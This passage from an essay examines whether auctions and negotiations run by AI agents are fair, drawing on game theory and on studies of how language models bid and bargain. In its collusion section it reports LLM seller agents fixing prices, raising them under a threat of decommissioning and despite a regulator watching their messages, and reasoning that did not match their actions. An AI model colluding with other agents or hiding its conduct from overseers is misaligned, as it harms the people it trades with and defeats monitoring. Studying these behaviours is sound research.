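Tomašev and colleagues admit that a more capable agent may bid more cleverly or get more out of the same resources, so equal credits may not remove unfair advantages. The auction also leaves out people who have no agent or don't want one to bid for them. Agents would need a deep understanding of their users' wishes, and large bids might need a person's approval. Any exchange between the currency and ordinary money would need regulation, because users would no longer start equal if some could buy extra credits.

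Clever bidding can change the result a lot. Suppose A's agent knows B's values and falsely reports almost the same ones, 30.1 for time and 69.9 for memory. The prices settle at about 30 and 70, so A buys all the time and spends its other 20 credits on 2/7 of the memory. A could get the same division as the divider in divide-and-choose. It is worth about 71.4 to A and just over 50 to B, and it still passes the envy test. One agent's lie would move the prices less if many agents were bidding, but the envy test alone can't protect a user from a cleverer rival.

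Tomašev and colleagues also state the envy test in two versions. The first requires that no user prefer another's bundle and leftover currency, and the second that no agent prefer them on its user's behalf. An agent's mistake can make an outcome pass one version and fail the other. Suppose each principal starts the second-price auction with 10 credits, which it can save for other nights. If the agents are accurate, the laboratory ends with the night and 3 credits. The newspaper values that combination at 10 credits, the same as the 10 it kept, so there is no envy.

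If the laboratory's agent believes the night is worth 6, the newspaper gets the night and keeps 4 credits. The laboratory's agent values that combination at 10 and has no complaint, but its principal values it at 14. So only the version about users matches the standard that matters. The first-price auction can fail this version even when the agents are accurate. The laboratory pays 6.67, and the newspaper values the night plus the laboratory's remaining 3.33 credits at 10.33.

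### Rules that treat everyone alike

An auction can apply the same rules to every bidder and still favour one of them. Deb and Pai (2017), in *Discrimination via Symmetric Auctions*, call an auction symmetric if bidders submit sealed bids, the highest bid above a reserve price wins, and payments depend on the bids but not on who made them. They prove that a seller who knows how the bidders' values are distributed can use such an auction to produce nearly all the outcomes economists usually study, including ones that favour particular bidders.

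Suppose, for example, that an operator knows from old records that the laboratory's values are always between 10 and 20 and the newspaper's always below 10. The operator runs a second-price auction between them with an extra rule: a bidder pays a fee of 2 if the other's bid is below 10 and receives 2 otherwise. A bidder's own bid doesn't affect whether it pays or receives the 2, so truthful bidding is still best for anyone who takes part. The rule doesn't name either bidder, but the laboratory always pays 2 and the newspaper always receives 2, because they face different rivals.

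This fee affects only the payments. The more general rules in Deb and Pai's proof also make the two sides bid differently, so they can change who wins. However, suppose the newspaper's values have the same distribution as the laboratory's except that each is 10 lower, and the operator wants the result it would get by adding 10 to every bid from the newspaper. No symmetric auction can produce that result, because the adjustment would make the two sides' bids look alike on average, and a rule based only on bids could not distinguish them.

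Deb and Pai were interested in laws such as California's Proposition 209, which bans favoured treatment by race, sex or ethnicity in public procurement. The usual way to comply is to make the auction anonymous, but their result implies that anonymity does little to restrict a seller who wants to harm or help a disadvantaged group. Forbidding the seller to charge or pay losing bidders is more restrictive, and would rule out the fee in the example, since the newspaper receives its 2 credits despite losing. Chen and Knyazev (2025), in *Optimal Discrimination-free Auctions*, find that the most profitable mechanism with discrimination-free results is a second-price auction in which the highest bidder's reserve price depends on all the losing bids.

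Anyone who defends an auction's result as pure procedural justice has to show that the rules are fair, and it isn't enough that the rules don't single out any bidder by name. The relevant comparison is between what two bidders can expect to pay for the same bid, given the rivals each faces.

### Can the bidders trust the auctioneer?

In the second-price auction, the laboratory's agent bids 10 and learns only that it has won and what it owes. If the operator charges 9.90 instead of 7, the agent can't tell, because another agent might have bid 9.90. Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, call a deviation from the rules safe if everything each bidder sees has an innocent explanation, and an auction credible if the auctioneer can't gain from any safe deviation. They quote an auctioneer in Connecticut who admitted charging an elderly customer his full bid on every lot, even when the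 second-highest bid was much lower.

A first-price auction avoids this problem because the winner already knows what it should pay. An ascending auction, in which the price rises until only one bidder is left, also avoids it, though less obviously. Suppose again that values are spread evenly from 0 to 12, and the newspaper drops out at 7. The operator could pretend that someone else is still bidding and raise the price to 8. But it knows only that the laboratory's value is between 7 and 12, so there is a one in five chance that the laboratory drops out too and the night goes unsold. The fake bid would bring in 6.4 credits on average, less than the 7 the operator is sure to get without it.

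Below a price of 6, a fake bid raises revenue on average. If the last rival left at 4, for example, raising the price to 6 would bring in an average of 4.5 rather than 4. The auction therefore has to start with a reserve price of 6, which removes the incentive to place a fake bid.

Akbarpour and Li prove that no revenue-maximising auction can be credible, strategy-proof and completed in one round of sealed bids. Their proof covers auctions in which only winners pay and bidders' values are drawn independently from the same distribution. The first-price auction isn't strategy-proof, the second-price auction isn't credible, and the ascending auction takes many rounds.

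Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang (2025) show in *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* that when only the seller knows her costs, even the optimal first-price auction is no longer credible. An ascending auction can still achieve the best result.

*Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* (2020) proposes a way around the trilemma. Bidders commit to their bids cryptographically in the first round, much as the two agents in the draw exchanged fingerprints, and reveal them in the second. The auctioneer then can't invent a second-highest bid after seeing the highest. As in the draw, the rules need a penalty for refusing to reveal. Otherwise the auctioneer could commit to many fake bids and reveal only the most profitable one.

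### How language models bid

Even when truthful bidding is the best strategy, an agent has to recognise this. Shah and colleagues had five language models bid in seven kinds of auction, with three bidders using the same model in each. In the private-value auctions below, they drew each bidder's value at random between 0 and 49 and told it to maximise its expected profit. The figures are the average gap between the actual and theoretically correct bids, as a percentage of the average correct bid. The human figures are estimates reconstructed from published experiments.

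| Bidder | First-price, private values | Second-price, private values | Second-price, common value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 24.8 | 5.6 | 18.2 |
| GPT-4o | 27.6 | 8.7 | 40.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24.1 | 9.7 | 27.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27.1 | 3.0 | 30.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.1 | 0.2 | 14.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.2 | 54.9 | 32.3 |

GPT-5-mini, the only reasoning model among the five, was almost perfect when each bidder knew its own value. It did worse in the common-value auction, where the item is worth the same to everyone but each bidder sees only a rough estimate. The highest estimate tends to be too high, so the winner can easily pay too much. The standard that the item should go to whoever values it most can't determine who should win this auction, because the value is the same for every bidder.

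The older models used similar strategies in different kinds of auction. Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-4o planned to bid below its value in 66 per cent of first-price auctions, 68 per cent of second-price auctions and 60 per cent of third-price auctions, in which the winner pays the third-highest bid. Bidding below value makes sense only in the first-price auction. With three bidders, the equilibrium bid in a third-price auction is twice the value. Shah and colleagues repeated sealed-bid auctions and showed the bidders the earlier results, but found no meaningful learning.

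If all bidders reduce their bids by the same proportion, the one who values the item most still wins. At 88 per cent of value, the laboratory would bid 8.80 and the newspaper 6.16. But errors varied from bid to bid. In one second-price auction, Gemini 2.0 Flash chose half its value as a starting point and bid $8.50 for an item worth $17. If the laboratory's agent did the same, it would bid 5 and lose to a newspaper that bid its full value of 7.

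Zhu and colleagues found that an ascending price clock reduced these errors in all four models they tested. On average, Gemma 3 27B bid $5.30 below its value in sealed-bid auctions and $0.30 below with the clock. For GPT-4o, the gap fell from $3.30 to $0.50. The clock makes the best strategy easier to see. While the price is below its value, an agent gets nothing if it leaves, and it can't lose money by staying in until the price reaches its value.

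The instructions also affected how accurately agents made sealed bids. A short explanation that the bid determines whether an agent wins, not what it pays, reduced the average error from $3.20 to $1.95. Telling the model to be risk-averse increased the error to $4.71, although truthful bidding is best for cautious bidders too. A principal who asks their agent to be careful could therefore lose auctions they should have won. More capable models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, bid almost truthfully without help.

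The ascending auction is thus easier for weak bidders and harder for a dishonest auctioneer to exploit. An agent can lose the protection against a dishonest auctioneer by announcing its strategy in advance. In Shah and colleagues' clock auctions, GPT-5-mini gave the best strategy outright and never completed the procedure price by price. If an agent tells the auctioneer beforehand that it will stay until the price reaches 10, the auctioneer knows as much as in a sealed-bid auction and can use fake bids to push the price to just under 10.

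### What collusion changes

Suppose the laboratory's and newspaper's agents collude in the second-price auction, and the newspaper's agent bids 0. The laboratory still wins but pays 4 instead of 7. The night goes to whoever values it most, so the auction meets that standard even though the operator receives 3 credits less. But if the two agents take turns winning, a night worth 10 to the laboratory sometimes goes to the newspaper, which values it at 7.

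Collusion also makes the outcome fail the envy test. If each principal started with 10 credits, the newspaper envies the laboratory, because it values the laboratory's night and remaining 6 credits at 13, more than its own 10 credits. The laboratory could share its savings with the newspaper, but then the manufacturer would envy the newspaper for having more than 10 credits without giving up anything for them.

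*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) studied collusion in a market where both buyers and sellers make offers. Five sellers valued each lot of metal at $80, five buyers valued it at $100, and each could trade one lot per round for 30 rounds. The competitive price was $90. All the sellers in the table used GPT-4.1. In some sessions they could message each other, received a message from their chief executive threatening to decommission them if profit margins fell, or learned that a regulator was monitoring their messages. The last column is estimated by dividing total profit by the average profit per lot.

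| Condition | Average price | Sellers' total profit | Estimated trades out of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 | 79 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 | 43 |
| Messages and oversight | $86.24 | $365 | 58 |
| Messages and pressure for profit | $96.26 | $378 | 23 |
| Messages, oversight and pressure | $96.16 | $450 | 28 |

The price ranges with and without messages overlap, but the effect of pressure is clear, and oversight barely reduced it. The sellers' high prices didn't make them richer overall, because many trades apparently never took place. Each missed trade lost $20 of value, so this market failed the standard of the highest value in a way that the second-price auction with two colluding agents did not. Collusion may not be the only cause. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that similar markets reach the competitive equilibrium less reliably with language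 models than with people, and treats collusion as one of several possible obstacles.

Agents can also keep prices high without exchanging messages. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three to eight agents set prices for the same product. This wasn't an auction, but the agents had the same incentive to collude. With a private channel, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a direct channel, they matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings. *Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion* found similar behaviour in repeated auctions where agents chose when to accept a payout posted by a platform. Prices became competitive again as the number of bidders grew, so admitting more bidders may help.

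Estimates of how common collusion is depend partly on who judges it. In *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, the model o3 read the logs of simulated auctions and scored how illegal the agents' conduct looked. It gave at least 7 out of 10 to 75 per cent of the games played by Grok 4, 51 per cent of those played by o3 itself and 23 per cent of those played by GPT-4o. An agent's stated reasoning isn't conclusive evidence of whether it colluded either. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) reports an experiment in which the model whose reasoning was most faithful to its actions still kept prices above the competitive level.

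If someone claims that an auction is perfect, collusion removes one of the assumptions behind the guarantee, but the result may still be right, and one can check it against the standard. If the claim is only that the auction usually gets the right result, collusion makes errors more frequent and more likely to favour the colluding agents. A claim of pure procedural justice fails completely, even if honest bidding could have produced the same price, because the fair bidding that was supposed to justify the price never took place. Limits on the outcome partly protect a quasi-pure auction. With a reserve price of 6, the laboratory and newspaper could have saved only 1 credit, instead of 3, by colluding.

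Collusion without any agreement is harder to judge. Three agents that run on the same model may each calculate that outbidding the others is pointless and bid low, without communicating or breaking any rule. Whether the resulting price is fair depends on whether independent competition is one of the auction's background conditions. It should be, because we trust an auction's price to reflect what rival bidders were willing to pay, and here it reflects only the lowest price that one model predicted would win.

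## Which type fits a negotiation between agents?

In a negotiation, the two sides work out the terms themselves and either can refuse, whereas in an auction the auctioneer's rules determine the winner and the price. To call a negotiated deal fair simply because both sides freely made it is to claim pure procedural justice. If one holds instead that there is a right deal, whatever the two sides agree to, then bargaining is perfect procedural justice if it always reaches that deal and imperfect if it only sometimes does.

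### Free agreement and threats

Suppose the newspaper has 4 hours of computing time that are worth 60 credits to it and 90 to the laboratory. Any price between 60 and 90 leaves both principals better off. On the pure reading, any price their agents agree on is fair, and nobody needs to know either value to judge it. Consent is a stronger defence here than in a draw because each side could have walked away, though how much that right is worth depends on what a side has without a deal.

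In *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* (1955), the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite used game theory to arbitrate between two neighbours whose music disturbed each other. Matthew plays jazz trumpet and Luke plays classical piano. Matthew would rather both play at once than neither, while Luke prefers silence to both playing at once. Matthew therefore has less to lose if they fail to agree, and Braithwaite's solution gives him 26 evenings of playing for every 17 Luke gets.

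Rawls (1958), in *Justice as Fairness*, objected that Matthew gets more evenings only because he has a threat advantage. In Rawls's variant of the example, Matthew is a drummer who doesn't care whether Luke plays his violin at the same time, and the same analysis lets Matthew play as often as he likes. Rawls wrote that "to each according to his threat" is "hardly the principle of fairness". He did not object to game theory as mathematics or as an account of how amoral egoists might behave.

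Agents can be in the same position. Suppose the laboratory and the newspaper share a network link for 30 nights, and using it alone for a night is worth 10 credits to either. If both use it at once, the newspaper's job fails, but the laboratory's may still partly work. Without an agreement, neither has a reason to leave the link free, so both use it every night. A simpler rule than Braithwaite's gives each side what it would get without an agreement and splits the remaining gain equally.

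| Laboratory's payoff when both use the link | Laboratory's nights | Newspaper's nights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 15 |
| 4 | 21 | 9 |
| 10 | 30 | 0 |

In the middle row, without a deal, the laboratory gets 120 credits over 30 nights and the newspaper gets nothing. Taking turns produces 300 credits, a gain of 180, and each side receives 90 of that gain. The laboratory gets extra nights only because its job tolerates interference. If the rules forbade using the link without an agreement, each side would get 15 nights in all three cases.

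Rawls later explained in *A Theory of Justice* that Braithwaite's analysis lacked a morally acceptable starting point. His remedy was the original position, where nobody knows which side they are on. *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka, 2025) quotes Rawls's even later statement that a fair agreement must eliminate "the bargaining advantages that inevitably arise over time".

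Those demands apply to choosing principles for a whole society. Two scheduling agents that didn't know which principal they worked for would have nothing to bargain about. For ordinary dealings, the 1958 article offers a more usable test, which is that a practice will strike people as fair if none of them feels taken advantage of or forced to give in to claims they consider illegitimate. Since the agents act for others, we should apply this test to their principals.

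Some bargaining power passes the test. If another buyer offers the newspaper 70 credits for its 4 hours, the newspaper doesn't take advantage of anyone by refusing to sell for 65. One might therefore allow each side to walk away but not to make the other worse off than if they had never met. That rule works for the sale because the newspaper owns its hours, but it doesn't work for the network link until someone has decided who is entitled to use it. The agents can't settle that by bargaining without relying on the advantages in question.

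### The Nash solution

The mathematician John Nash excluded threats like Matthew's from his theory. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who can't affect each other's well-being without consent. He assumed that they are rational, know each other's preferences and have equal bargaining skill, an assumption that experiments with negotiating AI agents call into question. He then required the deal to meet four conditions:

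- No other possible deal is better for both sides.
- If the two sides are in identical positions, they gain equally.
- If some of the deals they wouldn't have chosen become unavailable, they still choose the same deal.
- The deal doesn't depend on the units in which each side's preferences are measured.

Nash proved that only one rule meets all four conditions. It selects the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over their fallback payoffs, which are what they would get without an agreement.

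Suppose the laboratory and the newspaper have 100 credits to divide, and their fallback payoffs are 0 and 20. If the laboratory gets *x*, the newspaper gets 100 − *x*, which is 80 − *x* more than its fallback. The product of their gains, *x*(80 − *x*), is 1,500 when the laboratory gets 30, 1,600 at 40 and 1,500 at 50. The solution therefore gives 40 to the laboratory and 60 to the newspaper, and each gains 40.

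Nash's solution can change when the two sides can't pay each other. Suppose one night of computing is worth 10 credits to the laboratory and 7 to the newspaper, and neither gets it unless they agree on who should. If they can pay, the laboratory takes the night and gives the newspaper 5 credits, so each gains 5. If they can't, the solution is a coin toss. The fourth condition prevents the rule from comparing the laboratory's 10 with the newspaper's 7, so the laboratory's greater benefit doesn't improve its chances.

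This is a case of perfect procedural justice only if the Nash solution is the right split, which is doubtful. Nash described the solution as what each side should expect to get and justified equal gains by equal bargaining skill, though he also called the result a fair bargain. The solution also favours people who are less afraid of risk. Suppose neither side has a fallback, and the newspaper's principal is cautious and values credits by the square root of the amount, so that 100 credits are worth only twice as much to it as 25. The solution then gives the laboratory 66.7 credits and the newspaper 33.3. A poor principal may have good reason to be cautious, but its caution doesn't justify giving it a smaller share.

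### Alternating offers

Nash's conditions describe a deal but not how the two sides reach it. The economist Ariel Rubinstein modelled that process in 1982 as a series of offers. One side makes an offer, and the other accepts it or makes a counter-offer in the next round. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) compares this to haggling in a bazaar. A deal is worth less to each side the later it comes, so each side multiplies the deal's value by a number below 1, called its discount factor, for every round it has to wait. A more patient side has a higher discount factor.

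Suppose the laboratory makes the first offer, and let its discount factor be δ1 and the newspaper's δ2. Let *x* be the laboratory's share when it makes an offer, and *y* the newspaper's share when the newspaper makes one.

1. The newspaper could refuse and get *y* in the next round, which is worth δ2*y* now. The laboratory offers exactly that, so 1 − *x* = δ2*y*.
2. When the newspaper makes an offer, it similarly leaves the laboratory δ1*x*, so 1 − *y* = δ1*x*.
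3. Combining the two equations gives *x* = (1 − δ2)/(1 − δ1δ2).

Rubinstein proved that this is the only outcome in which neither side relies on a threat it wouldn't carry out. The newspaper accepts the first offer, so there is no delay.

| Laboratory's discount factor | Newspaper's discount factor | Laboratory's share | Newspaper's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
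| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.64 |

The second row is plausible because a newspaper that goes to press at midnight can't wait as long as a laboratory that could run its job tomorrow. Software agents can exchange offers in milliseconds, which removes nearly all the advantage of moving first but not the advantage of patience. If the discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8 apply to an hour and the agents make thousands of offers in that time, the laboratory still gets 0.68.

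Small fees can matter even more. Suppose delay itself does no harm, but each agent pays for its computing in every round. If a round costs the laboratory 1 credit and the newspaper 2, the laboratory gets all 100 credits in the model. If the costs are swapped, the laboratory gets only 1 credit, even though it moves first. Few people would call either split right, and a provider could reverse the result by changing its prices. Binmore and colleagues write that the theory has "only peripheral relevance" to the question of what a just agreement is.

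People don't always bargain as Rubinstein's model predicts. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* studied people with unequal discount factors and found that learning, rationality and fairness all affected the outcome. The explanation that best fit the data included a tendency to refuse unfair offers.

### When the two models agree

The Nash solution and alternating offers can lead to the same deal. In *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) analysed two versions of the offer game. In one, the parties prefer to settle sooner, and in the other, talks may break down after a refusal. The result in both approaches a Nash solution as the pressure to settle becomes negligible, if the modeller chooses the fallback and the measure of preferences to suit the version.

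Suppose talks over the 100 credits have a 10 per cent chance of collapsing after each refusal. A collapse would leave the laboratory with 0 and the newspaper with 20. If the laboratory makes the first offer, it gets 42.1. With a 1 per cent chance of collapse, it gets 40.2, close to Nash's 40.

The result is different if the newspaper's 20 credits are an offer from another buyer that it can take at any time by leaving. Two equally patient agents that exchange offers quickly would then split the 100 credits equally. The newspaper can't gain by threatening to leave for 20, because the laboratory knows the newspaper would rather stay and get 50. The other buyer's offer would affect the deal only if it were worth more than 50 credits.

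| Newspaper's alternative | Split if it counts as the fallback in Nash's rule | Split if the newspaper can leave to take it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 |
| 20 | 40 and 60 | 50 and 50 |
| 60 | 20 and 80 | 40 and 60 |

*An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) tested the idea that a bargainer's alternatives are irrelevant unless the bargainer would actually leave to take them. That idea predicted people's deals well compared with the conventional method, which treats alternatives as fallbacks.

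The split in Rubinstein's model of alternating offers is hard to use as an independent standard because it depends on who moves first, how much each agent loses with each round, and when an agent may leave. It is a prediction of what the procedure will produce. Nash's rule can serve as an independent standard if the parties first accept it. Bargaining by alternating offers would then be a perfect procedure for meeting that standard under the right conditions.

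### Rival standards

They might reasonably reject it. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) replaced Nash's condition about unavailable deals with a requirement that a side never lose when its opportunities improve, and showed that the new set of four conditions also leads to a unique solution. Their rule gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain without pushing the other below its fallback. For the 100 credits, each side could gain at most 80, so their rule and Nash's both give 40 and 60.

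The rules divide the machine's time and memory differently. A values the time at 60 and the memory at 40, while B values them at 30 and 70. If neither gets anything without an agreement, Nash's rule gives A all the time and B all the memory, worth 60 and 70 to them. The auction with equal money gave the same division. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives the division that met the standard of equal gains without waste, worth 63.6 to each side.

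Another example shows why the condition about opportunities is attractive. Suppose A and B can adopt a plan that gives A 100 credits of benefit and B none, a plan that does the reverse, or a compromise worth 75 to each. They can also use a weighted coin toss to choose between plans. Both rules select the compromise. Now suppose a new plan becomes available, worth 100 to A and 70 to B. It improves B's opportunities, because for any amount A gets between 0 and 100, B can now get more than before. Nash's rule nevertheless selects the new plan, which leaves B with 70 instead of 75. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule selects a lottery with a 77 per cent chance of the new plan and a 23 per cent chance of B's favourite plan, which gives each side an expected 76.9 credits.

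B could therefore object that, under Nash's rule, a better set of options has made it worse off. A could answer that the new plan produces 170 credits of benefit, while the lottery produces about 154 on average. Mathematics can establish which conditions lead to which rule, but choosing between the conditions is a moral choice. Until the parties make that choice, neither can accuse the other's agent of missing the right split.

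### Why worthwhile deals fail

People who disagree about how to split the gains from a sale can still agree that the sale should take place whenever the buyer values the good more than the seller does. That gives an independent standard for whether to trade, but not for the price.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that in many negotiations no procedure always meets this standard. Their theorem covers one seller and one buyer of a single object who know their own values but not each other's. The ranges of their possible values must overlap, so that neither side can be sure a sale is worthwhile, and every value within each range must be possible. Participation is voluntary, so neither side expects to lose by taking part once it knows its own value, and nobody outside the deal adds money.

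Suppose the seller's cost and the buyer's value are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If every worthwhile trade took place, the expected gain would be 1/6. To give both sides a reason to be honest, an operator could charge the buyer the seller's reported cost and pay the seller the buyer's reported value. Neither side's report would then affect its own price. But each side would receive the whole gain from every trade, so the operator would have to contribute an amount equal to that gain, which is 1/6 on average. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no smaller subsidy is enough.

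Without a subsidy, the best voluntary procedure completes a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 1/4. The gap between value and cost, *d*, has a density of 1 − *d*. The expected gain is therefore the integral of *d*(1 − *d*) from 1/4 to 1, which is 9/64, or about 84 per cent of 1/6.

A simple bargaining game achieves this result. Both sides name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the average of the two. Chatterjee and Samuelson found an equilibrium in which a seller with cost *c* asks for 2*c*/3 + 1/4 and a buyer with value *v* offers 2*v*/3 + 1/12. If the cost is 0.4 and the value is 0.6, the seller asks for 0.52 and the buyer offers 0.48, so they don't trade and lose a gain of 0.2. An auditor who saw only the two prices would conclude that no deal was possible. If the value is 0.7 instead,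 the buyer offers 0.55 and they trade at about 0.53.

| Procedure | Worthwhile trades completed | Expected gain | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every worthwhile trade, with a subsidy | 100% | 1/6 | 100% |
| Split the difference | 56% | 9/64 | 84% |
| Fixed price of 1/2 that both may refuse | 50% | 1/8 | 75% |

Splitting the difference loses 44 per cent of the worthwhile trades, but these are the ones with the smallest gains. The fixed price does slightly worse but is strategy-proof, so it may be the better choice for agents that can't reliably find the equilibrium.

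More capable agents can't get around the theorem, because it applies whatever the rules of the bargaining are. The proof uses the revelation principle, which says that for any equilibrium of any bargaining game, a trusted broker could ask both sides for their values, work out what they would have done in the game and impose the result. If no such broker can both make honest reporting worthwhile and complete every good trade, no exchange of offers can complete every good trade either. Delegating to skilled agents doesn't help if each principal can still gain by exaggerating to its own agent or telling it to hold out. The theorem also applies beyond simple sales. Figueroa (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, takes it as a starting point for negotiations over several assets at once, such as portfolios of related patents.

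Changing the conditions can help. If the seller's cost is always below 0.4 and the buyer's value is always above 0.6, a fixed price of 0.5 completes every worthwhile trade. Evidence of the true values, such as a receipt for the seller's costs, would also help, as it does in a trial.

Both principals could instead commit before they know their values. A procedure developed by d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet can then complete every worthwhile trade without a subsidy. In a version for this example that shares the gains equally, each side expects to gain 1/12 when it signs up. But a buyer who later learns that its value is below about 0.41 expects to lose, as does a seller whose cost is above about 0.59. The contract has to stop them from leaving, so the principals get efficiency only by giving up the right to refuse each deal, and the pure reading depends on that right.

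### One fairness rule, two estimates

In Myerson and Satterthwaite's model, deals fail because each side has a reason to hide how much it values the good. Deals can also fail when both agents honestly apply the same fairness rule. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) analyses a seller's agent that promises to leave the buyer a certain share of the good's value, and a buyer's agent that insists on a certain share. Each agent calculates the share from its own estimate of what the good is worth to the buyer.

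Suppose both shares are 20 per cent. The seller's agent estimates the value at 100 credits and asks for 80. The buyer's agent estimates it at 90 and will pay at most 72. They don't trade, although both believe that the buyer would benefit at any price up to 90. The seller's agent would have to leave at least 28 per cent of its own estimate for a trade to be possible. When the two shares are equal, the agents can trade only if the seller's estimate is no higher than the buyer's.

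An example with some of Xie's figures shows how much this can matter. The good is worth either 100 or 300 credits to the buyer, with equal probability, and costs the seller nothing. Each agent receives a high or low signal, which is correct 78 per cent of the time for the seller's agent and 72 per cent for the buyer's. Both agents use the 20 per cent rule.

| Seller's signal | Buyer's signal | Price asked | Buyer's limit | Buyer's limit if it also knows the seller's signal |
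|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 205 | 195 | 224 |
| High | Low | 205 | 125 | 173 |
| Low | High | 115 | 195 | 147 |
| Low | Low | 115 | 125 | 96 |

Every sale would be worthwhile, because the good is always worth at least 100 credits to the buyer and costs the seller nothing. Yet the agents fail to trade whenever the seller's signal is high, which is half the time. They fail even when both signals are high, because the seller's signal is more reliable and so the seller's agent makes a higher estimate.

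Verification helps only if it addresses the disagreement. Xie distinguishes proof that the seller's agent followed its rule from proof of the information it used. The first would not change any result in the table, since a price of 205 is still above a limit of 195. Proof of that information, the seller's signal, would make a sale possible when both agents' signals are high but prevent one when both are low, because the buyer's agent would then see that the good was probably worth less than it had thought. If both agents shared their signals and used the same estimate, the price would equal the buyer's limit in every case and they would always trade.

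Proof that the seller's agent followed its rule can still change what the principals ask for. In one of Xie's numerical examples, such proof leads the seller to restrain its pricing and the buyer to lower the share it demands from 25 to 5 per cent. These results come from a mathematical model, not an experiment. Xie also stresses that proof of compliance cannot show that a 20 per cent share is ethically correct.

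### Different negotiations, different types

The pure reading works best for the price of an ordinary sale, such as the newspaper's 4 hours, if both agents act within their authority, neither deceives the other and each can decline without being threatened. Strictly, such a sale is quasi-pure, because a price below 60 or above 90 would leave one principal worse off than before. An auditor should look for lies, threats and exceeded instructions. A price of 61 may be a reason to check for these, but it is not in itself evidence of them.

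The same sale can also be a case of imperfect procedural justice. If neither agent knows what the item is worth to the other, no voluntary and unsubsidised procedure can guarantee that every worthwhile sale goes through, so one failed negotiation doesn't show that either agent behaved badly. The question of whether the agents traded when they should have can belong to a different type from the question of whether the price was fair.

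Perfect procedural justice fits fewer cases. Suppose two departments of one company save 100 credits by sharing a machine, can check each other's accounts and have already agreed to split any saving equally. A right answer exists and their agents can be sure to reach it, but a spreadsheet could calculate it too, since the departments needed to negotiate only when they chose the rule.

None of the three readings makes the deal over the network link fair as long as the laboratory's advantage comes from its ability to disrupt the newspaper's work at night. An advantage that comes from patience is harder to judge. If the newspaper accepts 29 credits out of 100 because it goes to press at midnight, the laboratory may have done nothing wrong, since it didn't create that deadline. But the newspaper's consent is a much weaker defence of the price if the laboratory's agent spent the evening inventing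 queries to use up the time before midnight.

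## Are equal rules fair when the agents are unequal?

Two agents can follow the same rules even though one is much better at negotiating. Suppose the newspaper's agent sells its 4 hours for 66 credits when a better agent would have got 75. Nobody lied or made threats, and any price from 60 to 90 benefits both principals. On the pure reading, the price is fair if the background conditions hold. Rawls's conditions for bets were free entry, honesty and fair starting shares. He had no reason to add equal ability, because skill doesn't affect the toss of a fair coin. But negotiators can profit from greater ability, better information and faster replies, so a defender of the pure reading has to say which of these advantages are compatible with a fair start.

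### Project Deal

In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let AI agents trade their belongings for them (Anthropic, *Project Deal*, 2026). The company's model Claude interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy or sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to behave. Each participant had a budget of $100. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the company's Slack without consulting anyone.

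Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each participant's agent had a 50% chance of running on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest. Only one market, an all-Opus one, was real. Its agents listed more than 500 items and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the participants met to exchange the goods. The trades in the mixed markets were simulated, so nobody lost money by having the weaker model.

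| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per participant | 2.07 more | Yes |
| Chance of selling a listed item | 6.6 percentage points higher | No |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher | Yes |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower | Yes |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | No |

Added together, the two price effects imply that an item would cost $5.13 more when Opus sold it to Haiku than when Haiku sold it to Opus, or about 43 per cent of the $12 median price. Some differences were much larger. One seller sold the same broken folding bike to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku.

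The price effects cover only completed deals, so Anthropic warns that they may be overstated if Opus was better at finding good opportunities. The raw averages are even less reliable. Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. That $5.55 gap is more than twice the $2.45 estimated for the same item, so the two groups probably bought different things.

A higher price only moves money from one colleague to another, while a missed deal can leave both worse off. Participants in the real market averaged 5.4 deals each, counting purchases and sales, so making two fewer is a large loss. If we judge the market by whether worthwhile trades take place, the weaker model may have done more harm by missing deals than through the prices it accepted.

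The participants saw their results from all four markets and rated them before learning which market was real. The fairness scale ran from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 being even. Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku 4.06. If the two parties were the seller and the buyer, the average could hide a disadvantage to Haiku, because Haiku agents that sold too cheaply would move it in one direction and those that paid too much would move it in the other.

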